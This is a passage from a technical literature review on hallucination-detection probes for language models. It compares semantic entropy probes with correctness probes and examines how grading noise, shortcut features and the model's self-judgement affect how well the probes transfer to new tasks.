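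Shortcuts can also push a probe clearly below chance, as in the reversed 80/20 example, whereas unrelated directions should leave it near chance. In ProbeDrift, the last-layer probe for Llama scored below chance on short answers in two of the unseen settings. This is at most weak evidence for shortcuts, because each score comes from only one training run.

If semantic entropy probes transfer better because they avoid shortcuts, their lead over correctness probes should remain without yes-or-no questions and shrink when the correctness probe is trained on balanced data. A classifier that sees only the question should also do worse, relative to a probe, at predicting entropy than at predicting correctness.

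If shortcuts are the main problem, grading the answers more accurately shouldn't improve transfer much unless grading errors created the shortcut. In the 80/20 example, every label is correct and the probe still scores 0.20 on the new questions.

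## Do external and noisy labels explain the failure?

Grading errors probably explain some of the transfer failure, especially on long answers, but a large loss remains even when the grading is almost perfect. Random errors lower a correctness probe's score on both the training task and unseen tasks. Errors that depend on an answer's length or format can harm transfer more, because a probe can learn to predict them.

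Kossen and colleagues call correctness labels external and noisy. A label is external if it depends on facts that the model may not have, and noisy if the grader makes mistakes. These are separate problems, because a perfect grader would remove the noise but the labels would still be external.

### Errors that the model cannot recognise

If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its hidden state when it answers "Sydney" may look much like its hidden state when it correctly names another country's capital. No probe can separate two answers whose hidden states are the same, however accurate the labels are.

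Suppose a model is sure of its answers to 60 questions and gets 54 right, and is unsure of its answers to another 40 and gets 16 right. A probe that detects only whether the model is sure gives the right answer the higher score in 54 × 24 = 1,296 of the 2,100 right–wrong pairs. It gives the right answer the lower score in 96 pairs and ties in the other 708, so its AUROC is 0.79. If the label were whether the model was sure instead of whether the answer was right, the same probe would have an AUROC of 1.0.

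This limit cannot explain the transfer failure by itself, because it also applies to the training task. If the model's certainty predicted correctness equally well on a new task, the probe would score 0.79 there too. The score would fall if the model were more often confidently wrong on the new task, but then a semantic entropy probe would lose accuracy for the same reason.

External labels could still harm transfer indirectly, by encouraging shortcuts during training. If most of the six confident errors were about sport, a correctness probe could improve its training score by detecting sports questions. Doing so would not help a probe trained to predict whether the model is confident. External labels would then be one reason why correctness probes learn features of the task, rather than a competing explanation for poor transfer.

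### Random grading errors

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how grading errors affect AUROC. In the simplest case, half the answers are right and the grader flips a share $r$ of the labels at random. Let $A$ be the detector's AUROC with perfect labels, and pick one answer labeled right and one labeled wrong.

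- With probability $(1-r)^2$, both labels are true, and the detector ranks the pair correctly with probability $A$.
- With probability $r^2$, both labels are false. The answer labeled wrong is really the right one, so the detector agrees with the labels with probability $1-A$.
- With probability $2r(1-r)$, exactly one label is false. Both answers are then really right or both really wrong, and the detector agrees with the labels half the time.

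Adding these up gives the measured AUROC:

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-r)^2A + r^2(1-A) + r(1-r) = 0.5 + (1-2r)(A-0.5)$$

An AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.82 if 10% of the labels are flipped and 0.74 if 20% are. The damage is greater when right and wrong answers are unequal in number. If a model gets 90% of questions right and the grader flips 10% of the labels, half of the answers labeled wrong are actually right, and 0.90 becomes about 0.70. Santilli and colleagues' general formula covers this case. With $p$ as the share of "right" labels that are true and $q$ as the share of "wrong" labels that are true, it simplifies to

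$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (p+q-1)(A-0.5)$$

Neither $p$ nor $q$ depends on the detector. As long as $p+q$ is above 1, random errors in the test labels therefore pull every detector's result towards 0.5 and shrink the differences between detectors, without changing their expected order. With balanced classes and 10% of labels flipped, a true lead of 10 points for semantic entropy probes would appear as 8.

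Random errors in the test labels cannot explain the losses in ProbeDrift either. Stacey and colleagues used the same test answers and grader for every training set, so the same errors were present whether the probes did well or badly.

Errors in the training labels, by contrast, affect what the probe learns. With unlimited data, though, flipping labels at random with probability $r < 1/2$ would not change the best ranking of the answers. If an answer is correct with probability $\eta$ given its hidden state, the grader labels it correct with probability $r + (1-2r)\eta$, which still rises with $\eta$.

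With limited data, flipped labels have roughly the same effect as a smaller training set. Flipping a fraction $r$ of the labels shrinks the difference between the two classes' average hidden states by a factor of $1-2r$, while the variation around those averages stays about the same. Making up for this takes about $1/(1-2r)^2$ times as many examples, so 2,000 examples with 10% of labels flipped are about as useful as 1,280 clean ones. Losing a third of the data should make little difference, since even quadrupling it in ProbeDrift improved the middle-layer probe only slightly.

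Random label errors may still contribute to the lead of semantic entropy probes. If they lower correctness probes' scores by a few points on every task, they could hide the benefit of training on the property that the test measures. But the smaller benefit on unseen tasks would still need another explanation.

### Errors that depend on an answer's length

Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and half of each are correct. The grader rejects every wrong answer and accepts all 25 correct short answers, but only 10 of the 25 correct long ones. A probe that detects only length and scores short answers higher would have an AUROC of 0.66 against the grader's labels and 0.50 against the true labels.

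A probe that has learned a grader's bias toward short answers looks useful on its training task because the same grader labels the test questions. On a new task where all the answers are about the same length, the probe would do no better than chance. If the new task's references were long and the grader rejected short answers, the probe's AUROC would be below 0.5. Unlike random labeling errors, this bias produces a gap in performance between training and unseen tasks.

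Santilli and colleagues found that common graders make such errors. They compared seven kinds of grader on four datasets and four models, and asked four people to rate each of 450 answers from Qwen-2.5-7B. The answers were full sentences, while the references were usually short. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

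Pairs of people agreed with a kappa of 0.83 to 0.86, and a language model used as a judge agreed with people nearly as well, at 0.80 to 0.85. AlignScore reached 0.82 to 0.87. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the reference, had a kappa of 0 at the usual cut-off of 0.5. As with the F1 score, full sentences score low on ROUGE-L when the reference is short, so almost none passed the cut-off. Lowering it to 0.1 raised the kappa to about 0.46.

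Santilli and colleagues found that a probe trained on ROUGE-L labels learned the length bias in those labels. Its confidence scores had a rank correlation of −0.7 with the number of tokens in the answer, compared with 0.0 for a probe trained on a language model's labels. Answer length alone was competitive with uncertainty methods under word-overlap grading, but ranked last when a language model graded the answers.

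Features other than length can probably bias a grader and a detector together. Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual words could make a model less certain of its answer and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. A detector based on the model's uncertainty would then look better than it is, because the grader would wrongly reject the answers that the detector flags.

Semantic entropy was less strongly related to length in these experiments. Its correlation with the number of tokens was −0.3 with length-adjusted answer probabilities and 0.1 without the adjustment. A probe trained on entropy labels is therefore less likely to learn length than one trained on word-overlap labels.

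This bias is unlikely to explain much of the lead that semantic entropy probes had in Kossen and colleagues' experiments. They graded only short answers by word overlap, and five example answers in the prompt showed the model what form to use. Semantic entropy probes also led on sentence-length answers, which GPT-4 or GPT-4o graded.

### Training probes on better labels

Srey and colleagues compared training labels from ROUGE, AlignScore and a language model judge on three question-answering datasets, using answers from Qwen-3-8B. They tried many kinds of probe input and kept the test labels fixed, treating the judge's labels as the ground truth. Training on the judge's labels consistently gave the highest AUROC, but part of that advantage may come from using the same judge for training and testing. The comparison also did not test transfer.

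Their check of the graders is more informative about transfer. They compared 100 of the graders' labels from each dataset with a person's. The table shows the share on which the graders and the person agreed, with kappa in brackets. PopQA consists of questions about obscure people and things.

| Grader | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 85% (0.68) | 55% (0.23) | 95% (0.76) |
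| AlignScore | 87% (0.73) | 60% (0.22) | 95% (0.76) |
| Language model | 98% (0.96) | 94% (0.82) | 97% (0.88) |

ROUGE-L labels differed from the person's on 5% of PopQA answers and 45% of SciQ answers. If the errors were random and the classes balanced, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 on both datasets would score 0.86 on PopQA and 0.54 on SciQ, which would look like a transfer failure. A probe trained on several datasets at once could also learn to predict "wrong" on science questions because ROUGE-L often marks right answers to them as wrong.

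Stacey and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the AlignScore training labels in ProbeDrift with labels from GPT-5. The table shows the middle-layer probe's PRR for Llama-3.1-8B. The short answers come from SciQ and TriviaQA, and the long answers come from PubMedQA alone. In the "different task" setting, the probe was trained on several summarisation datasets.

| Answers | Training labels | Test grader | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Different task |
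|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Short | GPT-5 | AlignScore | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Short | AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Short | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Long | AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Long | GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Long | AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Long | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

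On short answers graded by GPT-5, switching to GPT-5's training labels improved probe performance by 0.12 in-distribution, 0.11 with leave-one-out training and 0.04 after training on a different task. Because the gain was largest in-distribution, the drop from in-distribution to different-task performance grew from 0.23 to 0.31. With AlignScore as the test grader, this drop shrank slightly, from 0.34 to 0.30. These changes are small compared with the variation between training runs and don't clearly show that the new training labels improved transfer on short answers.

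GPT-5's labels may not have been more accurate, however. One of the researchers compared pairs of answers and measured how well each grader's rankings matched their own using Somers' D, which is 1 if the grader always agrees and 0 if it agrees as often as it disagrees. On TriviaQA, GPT-5 scored 0.94 and AlignScore 0.84. On SciQ, GPT-5 scored 0.80 and AlignScore 0.84. With only 50 pairs per dataset, neither difference is reliable.

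AlignScore's high Somers' D on SciQ is compatible with Srey and colleagues' low kappa of 0.22, because a grader can rank answers well and still mislabel many of them at a fixed cut-off. Somers' D depends only on how AlignScore ranks the answers, while Srey and colleagues turned its scores into yes-or-no labels with a cut-off of 0.5. Somers' D also leaves out the 81% of SciQ pairs in which the person in ProbeDrift had no preference.

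### How the test grader changes the apparent loss

The same probe can appear to transfer well or badly depending on the test grader. The next table shows the probe trained on AlignScore's marks, tested separately on the two short-answer datasets.

| Test dataset | Test grader | In-distribution | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | AlignScore | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| SciQ | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| TriviaQA | AlignScore | 0.74 | 0.36 |
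| TriviaQA | GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.38 |

The probe trained on summarisation did almost as well on SciQ as the probe trained on SciQ itself when GPT-5 graded the answers, but it lost nearly half its score when AlignScore graded them. Random errors in AlignScore would have lowered both probes' scores in the same proportion, so this suggests that AlignScore's errors depend on some feature of the answers. The test is not very precise, because GPT-5 gave full marks to 91% of SciQ answers, which left few bad answers to detect. On TriviaQA, the probe lost about half its score with either grader, so bad grading cannot account for that failure.

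The choice of grader mattered even more on PubMedQA's long answers. When GPT-5 graded both the training and test answers, the probe kept 67% of its score after training on a different task and 45% with leave-one-out training. When AlignScore graded both, it kept 49% and 10%. But when the probe was trained on GPT-5's grades and tested on AlignScore's, it did slightly worse than chance even in-distribution, and when tested on ROUGE-L's, it scored −0.35.

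The two graders therefore seem to reward different things on this dataset. Stacey and colleagues found that the model answered some questions with a bare yes or no and added an explanation to others, and that AlignScore gave the bare answers low scores. Those answers may be correct, but they contain much less than PubMedQA's references, which are several dozen words long. A probe trained on these scores can learn to tell the two formats apart, which would not help it judge a news summary. Format is only part of the problem, though, because Stacey and colleagues report that separating the two kinds of answer was not enough for good performance.

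There may be no reliable grader for answers like these. On XSum news summaries, agreement with human preferences, measured by Somers' D, was 0.52 for GPT-5, 0.48 for ROUGE-L and 0.32 for AlignScore. A probe's poor score on long answers could mean that it transfers badly, that the test labels are poor, or both.

### Is semantic entropy easier to predict than correctness?

Kossen and colleagues support their explanation by comparing how well the probes performed on the training datasets. Semantic entropy probes had a higher AUROC for predicting high entropy than correctness probes had for predicting right answers. This was generally true for all four models that gave short answers. Kossen and colleagues consider AUROC a suitable measure of difficulty because it does not depend on how common each label is.

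The comparison shows that entropy labels were easier to predict, but not that noise in the correctness labels was the reason. In the earlier example, which had no grading errors, a probe that detected only whether the model was sure had an AUROC of 1.0 for that property and 0.79 for correctness.

Entropy labels can also be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. One is question format, as with the yes-or-no questions in BioASQ. Another is the threshold between high and low entropy. Kossen and colleagues choose it in a way that tends to leave few questions near the boundary, but they can't adjust what counts as a right answer in the same way. The threshold's effect is probably small, because splitting the questions in half by entropy worked nearly as well.

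The labels also draw on different amounts of evidence, since an entropy label uses ten sampled answers and a correctness label uses one. When a model gives two answers about equally often, its entropy will usually be high, but whether its top choice is right may be nearly random. A fairer comparison would train a probe to predict the share of the same ten answers that the grader accepts. If entropy were still much easier to predict, the number of sampled answers could not explain why.

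Even a fair comparison on the training datasets would be weak evidence about transfer, which depends on whether the same hidden-state features predict the label on both the training task and the new one. A probe can predict a question's subject very accurately from hidden states, but subject is the kind of feature that fails on a new task.

### Errors in the entropy labels

Semantic entropy labels contain errors too, because ten samples give only a rough estimate of how a model's answers are distributed. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. Its true semantic entropy is 0.33 nats, but all ten samples will agree in 35% of cases, which gives an estimate of zero.

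Entropy estimates from small samples are also too low on average. If the true shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90, but estimates from ten samples average about 0.79 and typically vary by about 0.2 in either direction. A question near the threshold could therefore get a different label if someone sampled the answers again.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reduces this error with a Bayesian estimate. It averages the entropies of all the distributions over meanings that could have produced the samples, giving more weight to the likelier distributions. For example, if there are two possible meanings and all distributions are equally likely beforehand, ten identical answers give an estimate of 0.25 instead of zero.

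The method also uses the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. The probability of a meaning must be at least the total probability of the different sampled strings that express it, which rules out many distributions. The method draws more samples for questions where its estimate is still uncertain. Ciosek and colleagues needed only 59% as many samples as the standard method to detect false answers equally well, so the standard method leaves a good deal of information unused.

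Answers that never appear in the sample are another source of error. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names five candidates when asked whose coronation a march was written for. The five strings have a total probability of 0.8 in one case and 0.4 in another. The version of semantic entropy that uses probabilities rescales both totals to 1, so it gives the same value for both, even though the model is much less certain in the second case. The paper's alternative keeps track of the missing probability and gives 1.83 bits for the first case and 2.20 bits for the second.

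Kossen and colleagues' labels count answers instead of weighting them by probability, so this rescaling does not affect them directly. Repeated sampling would usually produce more varied answers in the second case, but counting still gives no weight to a meaning that was never sampled.

The entailment model also makes mistakes. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues point out that its judgements can be inconsistent. For example, it may match answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Because the clustering algorithm compares each new answer with only one member of a cluster, the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. Some of these errors may also vary with the task. Long answers often include different details, so they are less likely to entail each other. A dataset with longer answers could therefore have higher measured entropy even if the language model is no less certain.

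Semantic entropy probes transferred well despite these errors, which makes it less plausible that noise alone explains why correctness probes transfer poorly. Noise would still be a good explanation if the entropy labels had far fewer errors than the correctness labels, or errors less tied to particular tasks, but Kossen and colleagues did not measure the error rate of either label. If the errors in the entropy labels are random, hidden states predict the model's true semantic entropy even better than the reported AUROCs suggest.

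### What the explanation predicts

If grading errors cause the transfer failure, correctness probes should transfer well between tasks that allow almost perfect grading. Multiple-choice questions are a good test, because a program only has to compare the model's letter with the answer key. Yet Ha and Vo's probe for multiple-choice exam questions was barely better than guessing on multiple-choice common-sense questions. Probes can therefore transfer poorly even with hardly any grading errors. This result doesn't rule out external labels as a cause, because the labels still come from an answer key.

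Researchers could test the effect of random errors by flipping a known share of the training labels. The formula and the data-size argument suggest that scores would fall on both the training task and unseen tasks. If random errors were the main cause of the semantic entropy probe's lead, flipping entropy labels at the grader's error rate should remove most of that lead.

If label errors depend on answer length or format, having people or a reliable language model regrade the training answers should improve a correctness probe's performance more on unseen tasks than on the training task. It should also weaken the relationship between the probe's scores and answer length. The label swap in ProbeDrift partly supports this, since the probe kept more of its performance with GPT-5's labels on PubMedQA, but not on short answers.

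If the external part of the explanation is right, accurate grading will not be enough for good transfer. Removing the training questions on which certainty and correctness disagree (confident errors and lucky guesses) should help. In the example with 100 questions, this would remove 6 confident errors and 16 lucky guesses, and the correctness labels on the other 78 would match the model's certainty exactly. A correctness probe trained on those 78 should then transfer about as well as a probe trained on certainty.

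## Do the probes that transfer read correctness or the model's own judgement?

The part of a correctness probe's signal that transfers to a new task seems to follow the model's own judgement of its answer more closely than the answer's correctness. The best evidence comes from answers that the model misjudges. Probes also work on answers written by a different model, so some of what they detect must be available in the text. None of these studies measured semantic entropy, so they only indirectly support the case for semantic entropy probes.

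### Why agreement hides what a probe detects

Self-judgement here means whether a model answers yes or no when asked afterwards if its own answer is correct. It usually agrees with actual correctness, so the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose a model gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and later answers yes for 90 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. A probe that detects only this yes or no scores the right answer higher in 90 × 80 = 7,200 of the 10,000 right–wrong pairs and lower in 10 × 20 = 200. The other 2,600 are ties, which each count as half, so the probe's AUROC for correctness is 0.85.

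That would be a good result for a correctness probe, and it gives no sign that the probe ignores correctness. But on the 30 answers where judgement and correctness disagree, the probe ranks every wrong answer above every right one. Jayabahu (2026) points out more generally in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that if two labels agree on every training example, the training data cannot show which one a probe has learned.

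### Four kinds of answer

Lu therefore tested probes on the disagreements. Each model answered each question eight times. Lu kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each at random, and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. An answer counts as endorsed if the probability of "Yes", relative to "No", was at least 0.7, and as rejected if it was at most 0.3. Lu dropped the question if either answer fell in between. This leaves four kinds of answer:

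| | Endorsed by the model | Rejected by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

The hidden state comes from the last token of the answer, before the model is asked to judge it, so it cannot reflect the wording of that request. If $\mu_A$ is the average hidden state of the answers in group A, and so on for the others, the three directions Lu compares are

$$W_{\text{mix}} = \mu_A - \mu_D$$

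$$W_{\text{self}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\big]$$

$$W_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\big]$$

The self-judgement direction $W_{\text{self}}$ is the average of two differences between endorsed and rejected answers, one computed among right answers and the other among wrong answers. The correctness direction $W_{\text{correct}}$ is computed the same way from the differences between right and wrong answers, among endorsed answers and among rejected ones. The mixed direction $W_{\text{mix}}$ is the sum of these two directions and resembles what a probe would learn from data in which correctness and self-judgement always agree.

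The test uses only right answers that the model rejected (group B) and errors that it endorsed (group C). A direction should score group B higher if it tracks correctness, and group C higher if it tracks self-judgement.

### Results on four models

Lu tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on two domains that call for very different skills: mathematics problems with numerical answers, and questions about which actor played a given character in a film. The table gives AUROCs on groups B and C in the domain not used for training, averaged over layers 40% to 80% of the way through each network. The last column is for a simpler direction, the average of all right answers minus the average of all wrong ones, which uses no self-judgement labels.

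| Model | Transfer | Self-judgement direction, predicting self-judgement | Correctness direction, predicting correctness | Correctness labels only, ranking endorsed errors above rejected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths to films | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films to maths | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths to films | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films to maths | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.567 |
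| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths to films | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films to maths | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.788 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths to films | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.874 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films to maths | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.686 |

The self-judgement direction transferred above chance in all eight cases (0.572 to 0.928), and the correctness direction scored below chance in all eight (0.167 to 0.441). The last column, which is the most relevant to ordinary correctness probes, shows results for a direction computed from correctness labels alone. Even this direction ranked endorsed errors above rejected right answers more often than not in all eight cases (AUROC 0.567 to 0.874).

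The two labels are opposites for all of these answers, so an AUROC of 0.167 for correctness is an AUROC of 0.833 for self-judgement. The correctness direction therefore does transfer a signal, but where the labels disagree, that signal tracks the model's judgement.

The pattern also held on two question sets that Lu did not use for training, the MMLU exam and a two-option version of TruthfulQA. In all sixteen tests, the self-judgement direction scored above chance (0.544 to 0.823) and the correctness direction scored below it (0.206 to 0.487). The difference between the two directions in the maths and film transfers remained after Lu adjusted for the answer's length and the probability the model gave it.

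### Why a correctness direction can rank errors first

An AUROC below 0.5 does not mean that the correctness direction contains no information about correctness. Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions, with these averages:

- A, endorsed and right: (2.5, 0.5)
- B, rejected and right: (−1.5, 0.5)
- C, endorsed and wrong: (1.5, −0.5)
- D, rejected and wrong: (−2.5, −0.5)

The formulas give (4, 0) for the self-judgement direction and (1, 1) for the correctness direction. Along the correctness direction, A scores 3, C scores 1, B scores −1 and D scores −3. Right answers score higher than wrong ones among both endorsed and rejected answers. But endorsed wrong answers still score higher than rejected right ones, because self-judgement affects the hidden state much more than correctness does and the two directions overlap.

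Something similar seems to happen in the real models. Lu fitted a regression to all four kinds of answer, comparing only answers to the same question. After transfer, scores along the correctness direction rose with correctness in every case (coefficients of 0.10 to 0.23), but they rose more with self-judgement (0.35 to 0.69). In six of the eight transfers, the self-judgement direction had a slightly larger coefficient for correctness than the correctness direction did.

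Poor transfer is only part of the problem. The correctness direction scored below 0.5 on the disagreements in seven of eight cases even on new questions from its own training domain. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, where the direction scored 0.693.

A probe that reads the model's own judgement equally well on every task could still appear to transfer poorly, because that judgement predicts correctness better on some tasks than on others. In Lu's sample, OLMo-3-7B endorsed 74% of its right answers about films and 23% of its wrong ones, so a probe that detected endorsement perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.755 for correctness. On mathematics, the model endorsed 71% of its right answers and 61% of its wrong ones, so the same probe would have an AUROC of only 0.551.

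### Limits of the test

Lu kept a question only if the model gave at least one right and one wrong answer in eight attempts, which excludes every question that the model always gets wrong. Both judgements also had to be confident, which cut the pairs of answers for OLMo-3-7B on mathematics from 1,584 to 362. Disagreements made up between 25% and 45% of the remaining answers, but the selection makes this a poor estimate of how common they are in ordinary use.

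Lu's directions are all differences between averages, which may matter a good deal. In the two-dimensional example, the direction (0, 1) separates right from wrong perfectly, but neither a difference between averages nor any mixture of Lu's three directions weighted towards self-judgement would find it. A logistic regression trained on all four kinds of answer could find it, because it can give little weight to a dimension that varies a lot for other reasons. Lu's results therefore apply most directly to simple probes like those of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, which also use differences between averages. They are weaker evidence about regression probes and do not cover nonlinear ones. The largest model Lu tested had 14 billion parameters.

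Self-judgement is also a crude measurement. Llama-3.1-8B rejected two thirds of its right answers about films, and Qwen2.5-7B endorsed three quarters of its wrong answers in mathematics. Some of this probably reflects a general bias towards yes or no. On the two multiple-choice tests, Lu replaced Yes and No with the letters X and Y and swapped their meanings, and the pattern remained. The directions therefore probably don't track only a preference for the word "Yes", though they could still track how familiar or fluent an answer seems.

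### Separate features for uncertainty and incorrectness

The two directions overlap, but smaller parts of the hidden state might still represent uncertainty and error separately. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for such parts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to express each hidden state as a combination of features, with only a few active at a time. The one for Llama-3.1-8B has 32,768 features at each layer.

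The researchers used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four answer letters. They called the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest entropy "uncertain", and left out the middle half. Features are associated with uncertainty if they are more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right answers, and with incorrectness if they are more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right answers.

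To see what the features do, the researchers suppressed them by setting each feature's activity to zero while the model was answering. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order.

| Feature is associated with | Number found | Share that kept this label with a different threshold | Effect of suppression on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700; 7,766 | 39%; 61% | Worst single feature: −10.2; −8.7 |
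| Incorrectness only | 255; 3,778 | 7.5%; 16.4% | Average single feature: −0.03; −0.01 |
| Both | 102; 934 | 90%; 63% | Selected group together: +1.1; +0.2 |

Suppressing some uncertainty features badly damaged the model's answers, while suppressing incorrectness features had almost no effect. Patel and colleagues also tested features associated with both uncertainty and incorrectness. They used half the questions to select the features whose removal lowered entropy without lowering accuracy, then suppressed those features together on the other half. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and lowered average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21. Suppressing random features that had passed the same selection barely changed either measure, so the selection alone does not explain the effect.

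Suppressing a feature shows whether the model uses it to choose its answer. A probe needs only a correlation, so a feature with no effect on the answer could still predict errors very well. The classifier results are therefore more relevant to probing. Classifiers trained on the incorrectness-only features predicted errors at close to chance, while one using three features associated with both uncertainty and incorrectness, all from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, reached an AUROC of 0.787. The entropy of the answer letters reached 0.805 without a classifier.

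The incorrectness-only group may not be a real group. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of its features in Llama-3.1-8B and 16.4% in Gemma-2-9B kept the label. Most of the others were also associated with uncertainty. A feature is labelled "incorrectness only" when a statistical test fails to find a link with uncertainty, and adding the middle half of the questions made such links easier to find. Patel and colleagues reply that the stricter threshold picks out the clearest cases, and that these had no effect when suppressed. The study also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some probably passed by chance.

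This fits Lu's finding that the usable error signal is mixed with the model's own state, but is much weaker evidence that the model has a separate signal for being wrong. Both models are small, and features that have no effect in a multiple-choice test may matter when a model writes longer answers.

### Predicting the model's verdict on another task

If correctness probes transfer because they read the model's own judgement, a probe trained to predict that judgement directly should also work on a new task. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found that such a probe transferred in one direction but not the other.

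The researchers showed Gemma 3 27B its own short answers to 7,227 TriviaQA questions and asked for a verdict on each, Y or N. The model could then answer again, and it usually gave the same answer. The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the line break just after the first answer, before the request for a verdict. The second task was MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers used only the "neutral" cases, because the verdicts hardly varied on the rest. The table shows AUROCs for probes trained on different labels.

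| Label | TriviaQA only | MNLI only | TriviaQA to MNLI | MNLI to TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the first answer | 0.986 | 0.868 | 0.587 | 0.934 |
| Second answer is right | 0.891 | 0.697 | 0.560 | 0.549 |
| Second answer is right, after a wrong first answer that the model changed | 0.621 | 0.862 | 0.547 | 0.477 |

The verdict probe trained on MNLI lost only 0.05 on TriviaQA, but the one trained on TriviaQA was barely better than guessing on MNLI. Probes trained on whether the second answer was right transferred poorly in both directions. Because all the probes used the same hidden states, the comparison favors the internal label, but a single pair of tasks is weak evidence.

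Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the MNLI probe found a general feature of evaluation, while the TriviaQA probe relied on features more specific to trivia. If so, a probe can learn features of its training task even when the model supplies the labels. The weight vectors of the two verdict probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, though this is about ten times the typical magnitude for two random directions in 5,376 dimensions.

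On TriviaQA, the verdict probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the model's verdict and at 0.46 with correctness. The first correlation is high partly because the probe was trained on the verdict. The verdict predicted correctness poorly, because the model said yes to 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. A detector that returned only this yes or no would have an AUROC of about 0.65.

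Asking a model to evaluate a finished answer adds information that the answer's own probability does not contain. Among wrong answers, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.83 with the strength of the model's verdict, but only 0.02 with the average log probability of the answer's tokens.

### Answers that a different model wrote

A model's hidden states can reflect who wrote the text it is reading only through clues in the text itself. Researchers can therefore give a model an answer that another model wrote, and apply a probe to the reader's hidden states. This test keeps the probe on one reader and changes only the writer, whereas Deng and colleagues moved a probe from one model's hidden states to another's and found that it failed.

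In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) did this with answers based on supplied passages. Six models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2, had generated the answers, and human annotators had marked any statement that the passage did not support. Four other models were given the passage, the question and the answer. Linear probes on these four models' hidden states, averaged over the answer, detected unsupported answers with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. Leaving the answers of one of the six models out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

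These labels make the task easier for an outside reader, because whether a passage supports an answer can be judged from the text alone, while checking a trivia answer may require knowledge that isn't in the text. The study also did not test probes on the writers' own hidden states, so we do not know how much the outside readers missed.

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, study a task closer to ordinary error detection. Their detectors add a few trainable vectors to the model's input and apply a linear probe. They trained one on each model's own TriviaQA answers and tested it on answers from the others, using three sizes of Qwen3 and, in a second comparison, Gemma 3 12B. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, which suggests that it helps somewhat to use the same model for detection as for answering. But the best detector for a given set of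 answers was usually the one built on the largest model, Qwen3-32B, even when a smaller model had generated them.

The second comparison is more informative because it holds the answers fixed. A larger model has learned more facts and can detect more errors, and this seems to have outweighed any information found only in the hidden states of the model that wrote the answers. Ashuach and colleagues had similarly found that, before the answer begins, probes on another model's hidden states usually did as well as probes on the model's own.

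Probes apparently transfer much better to a new writer than to a new task. Mrykhin and Malykh used Gemma 3 12B as both writer and reader, and ordinary linear probes scored only 0.51 to 0.57 when trained on two of their three datasets and tested on the third. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes also did less well on summaries and dialogues from another benchmark, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.80, though they held up on its question-answering data.

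These results are compatible with Lu's if "self-judgement" is mostly a judgement of the answer presented, whoever wrote it. In Lu's multiple-choice tests, the researcher inserted each answer letter, so the model never chose one. Kumaran and colleagues also had Gemma judge wrong answers from GPT-4o. On the same 1,929 questions, Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible substitutes and 2% of unrelated ones. A probe trained on Gemma's verdicts about its own answers predicted Gemma's verdicts on substitutes that were related to the topic but clearly wrong, with an AUROC of 0.84.

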